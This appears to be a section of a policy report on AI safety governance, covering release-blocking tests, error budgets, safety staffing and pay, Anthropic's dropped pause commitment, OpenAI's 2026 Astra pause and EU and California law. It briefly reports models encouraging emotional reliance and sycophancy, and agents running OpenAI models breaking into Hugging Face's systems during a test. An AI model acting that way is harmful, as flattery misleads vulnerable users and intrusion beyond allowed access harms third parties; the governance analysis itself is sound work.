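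OpenAI has done better on communication and on the range of its tests. It now publishes safety results, including regressions, even for routine updates to ChatGPT. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new tests, including one for emotional reliance. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that disallowed sexual content will rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and states that the model still meets the company's safety bar. This is close to the written record that an open trade-off requires, but it doesn't specify where the bar was set or who applied it.

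A blocking rule can also fail because its test is poor. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) reported that the company's launch decisions relied on sets of difficult prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked how well those prompts had predicted changes in real use. Among 13 cases in which a type of bad answer became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the prompts predicted the right direction in 7, about the number expected by chance.

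Their alternative takes recent conversations with the old model and has the new model rewrite the last answer. It got 12 of the 13 right but missed a large change that the difficult prompts did not cover. With GPT-5.4, answers that encouraged emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, while the simulation forecast 10.6. Williams and colleagues finalised that forecast after the release, so it didn't influence the launch. Even if it had been ready earlier, it would not have given anyone a reason to stop the release.

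### Designs from spaceflight, oil and software

The Columbia investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority with direct funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would control the shuttle's technical standards, have sole power to grant exceptions to them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify independently that each shuttle was ready to fly. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a group that controls the safety thresholds, has a budget the product division can't cut and gains nothing from an early launch.

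NASA adopted a version of this. In 2006, its chief engineer and its top safety official both recommended against a shuttle launch because foam might again come off the tank. The head of NASA overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely. The reform produced a clear objection and an answer from a named person, which the engineers on Columbia's last mission never got, but it did not give the objectors a veto.

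NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost a shuttle on 2 of the first 113 flights, and at that rate there was about a two-thirds chance that 22 flights in a row would succeed without any improvement. NASA had also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and begun inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so any improvement may have come from those changes instead.

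After the Texas City explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to appoint a director with expertise in refinery safety and to track warning signs such as leaks. A panel chaired by James Baker, a former secretary of state, recommended an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for at least five years. BP accepted the panel's recommendations, but in 2009 federal inspectors proposed a fine of $87 million, largely because BP had not corrected hazards at Texas City as it had agreed to. The next year, 11 people died when a rig drilling a BP well exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The second accident suggests that a reform in one division may not spread to others, though it doesn't test the panel's proposals, because the panel had examined only refineries. This is a reason for an AI company to give whoever can stop the release of its most powerful model the same authority over a chatbot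 update.

Software companies have a gentler method called an error budget, which is the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. If a company promises that its website will work 99.9% of the time, the site may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Engineers can release new features as they like until the site uses up that allowance. After that, they may release only urgent fixes until the service is reliable again. This gives product teams their own reason to care about reliability, since too many failures will hold up their new features.

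An AI developer could do the same for common, moderate harms. Suppose OpenAI had set a budget of 20 answers per 100,000 that encourage emotional reliance, averaged over 13 weeks. At GPT-5.2's rate, it would have used 63% of that budget. At GPT-5.4's rate, with steady traffic, it would have used all of it in about eight weeks and then had to stop releasing other changes to ChatGPT until it fixed the fault.

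The evidence for error budgets comes mostly from engineers' accounts of their own companies, not from controlled comparisons. Error budgets also fit AI models less well than websites, because outages are easy to notice but harm to a lonely user may never be counted. A team could also protect its budget by choosing a lenient grader, so someone outside the team should control the measurement. No company should have an allowance for severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon, because a single failure could be too many.

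### Staff, computing power, time and pay

People with the authority to stop a release also need the means to find out whether they should. A condition attached to each piece of work is easier to enforce than a pledge spread over several years, like the one OpenAI made to its Superalignment team. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their answers, so the monitoring grows as they use more. The requirement protects monitoring but not research into less dramatic faults.

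Totals are less informative. OpenAI reports that its automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards used more than 700,000 hours of computing, the equivalent of about 80 years on one powerful chip. Outsiders can't tell whether that was generous without knowing how much computing went into training the model.

Safety testing usually loses time before it loses other resources. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing by April 2025. If the launch date is fixed and the model is two weeks late, testing loses those two weeks. A minimum testing period that starts only when the final version is ready would delay the launch instead. This rule is easy to check because it requires only the date the final version was ready and the launch date.

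Safety staff should not depend on growth targets for their pay or on product managers for their promotion. Product managers need a weaker growth bonus, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies, or one that they lose if a serious fault appears later. If staff are paid for a safety score, they may stop reporting problems. BP based its bonuses for the last quarter of 2010 entirely on safety, but a single quarter after a disaster can't show what such a scheme does in normal times.

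Anthropic relies partly on publicity to protect safety work. Its policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which the company reports its own progress. Anthropic says the roadmap should force it to do work that can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The goals aren't binding, but the company says it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them.

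### Promises to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development if its models approached a dangerous level of capability before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped this promise. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, stresses in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was much harder than it had expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the models were dangerous. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable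 intelligence agencies.

The main argument was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful one pauses while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The careful one would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

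This argument is sound if a pause would raise the risk from rivals by more than it lowered the risk from the company itself. But any developer that considers itself more careful than the rest can use it, and several do. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose.

Critics objected mostly to the broken trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees described the old policy as binding. Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to change as it learned more. Both accounts can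 be true, but others can't rely much on a promise that a company can revise when keeping it becomes difficult.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but it may stop waiting if it loses its lead. The company says it would also strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

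Six months later, it was OpenAI that paused. During a cybersecurity test, agents running OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's own statements give the sequence:

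| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| 18 August | A two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | The large run restarted |
| 1 September | Astra meets the Critical threshold; parts of its development and release had been delayed |
| 3 September | Astra released |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the two-week pause the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, and notes that the company's framework had committed it to do so at the Critical level. The written rule may have led to the pause, but OpenAI would have wanted to fix the weaknesses exposed by the break-in even without it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company used the pause, which followed the break-in, to strengthen its training systems. No outsider has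 confirmed how much work stopped, and OpenAI has not said when it would otherwise have released Astra.

The pause still weakens the claim that competition makes any unilateral delay impossible, since OpenAI stopped some of its most important training and released its most capable model less than three weeks after announcing the pause. It is little evidence about whether a company could delay for six months. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the time, while Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed its listed safeguards. A company has the strongest motive to change a threshold when a model has just crossed it, which is also when the threshold is most useful.

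### What the law requires

Outside rules could make such commitments harder to abandon. The two most relevant are the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show they comply with the AI Act, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026.

| | EU code, safety chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
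| Main dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation | Specified incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage |
| Main duties | Define acceptable risk in advance and proceed only if the model meets it | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| Power over a model | The European Commission can restrict or recall it under the AI Act | None to stop a release; fines of up to $1 million per violation |

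The EU code comes closest to requiring a test that can block a release. It also asks signatories to give their risk staff enough money, computing power and independence, but it largely lets the developer define what risk is acceptable. SB 53 has a similar gap because a large developer must follow its published framework but can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 framework separate from its voluntary policy. If it had decided to drop a pause commitment from the SB 53 framework, the law would have required it to explain the decision but would not have prevented it.

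Neither set of rules is likely to catch ordinary sycophancy, which doesn't cause 50 deaths in a single incident. The EU code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health. A model that encouraged delusions in very large numbers of people might therefore qualify, but an update that only made a model praise users' business ideas probably would not.

Small developers and fine-tuned models mostly fall outside the rules too. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter version, that works out to about 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the EU's threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. AI Sweden's further pre-training used about 1.5% as many tokens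 as Meta's training. A project can therefore remove a model's refusals, or leave them out, without coming near either limit.

Narrower laws sometimes cover what these leave out. California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors to take breaks. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law covers some harms that followed from pursuing user approval, but it doesn't require a company to compare a new version with the last one or to hold back a release that does worse.
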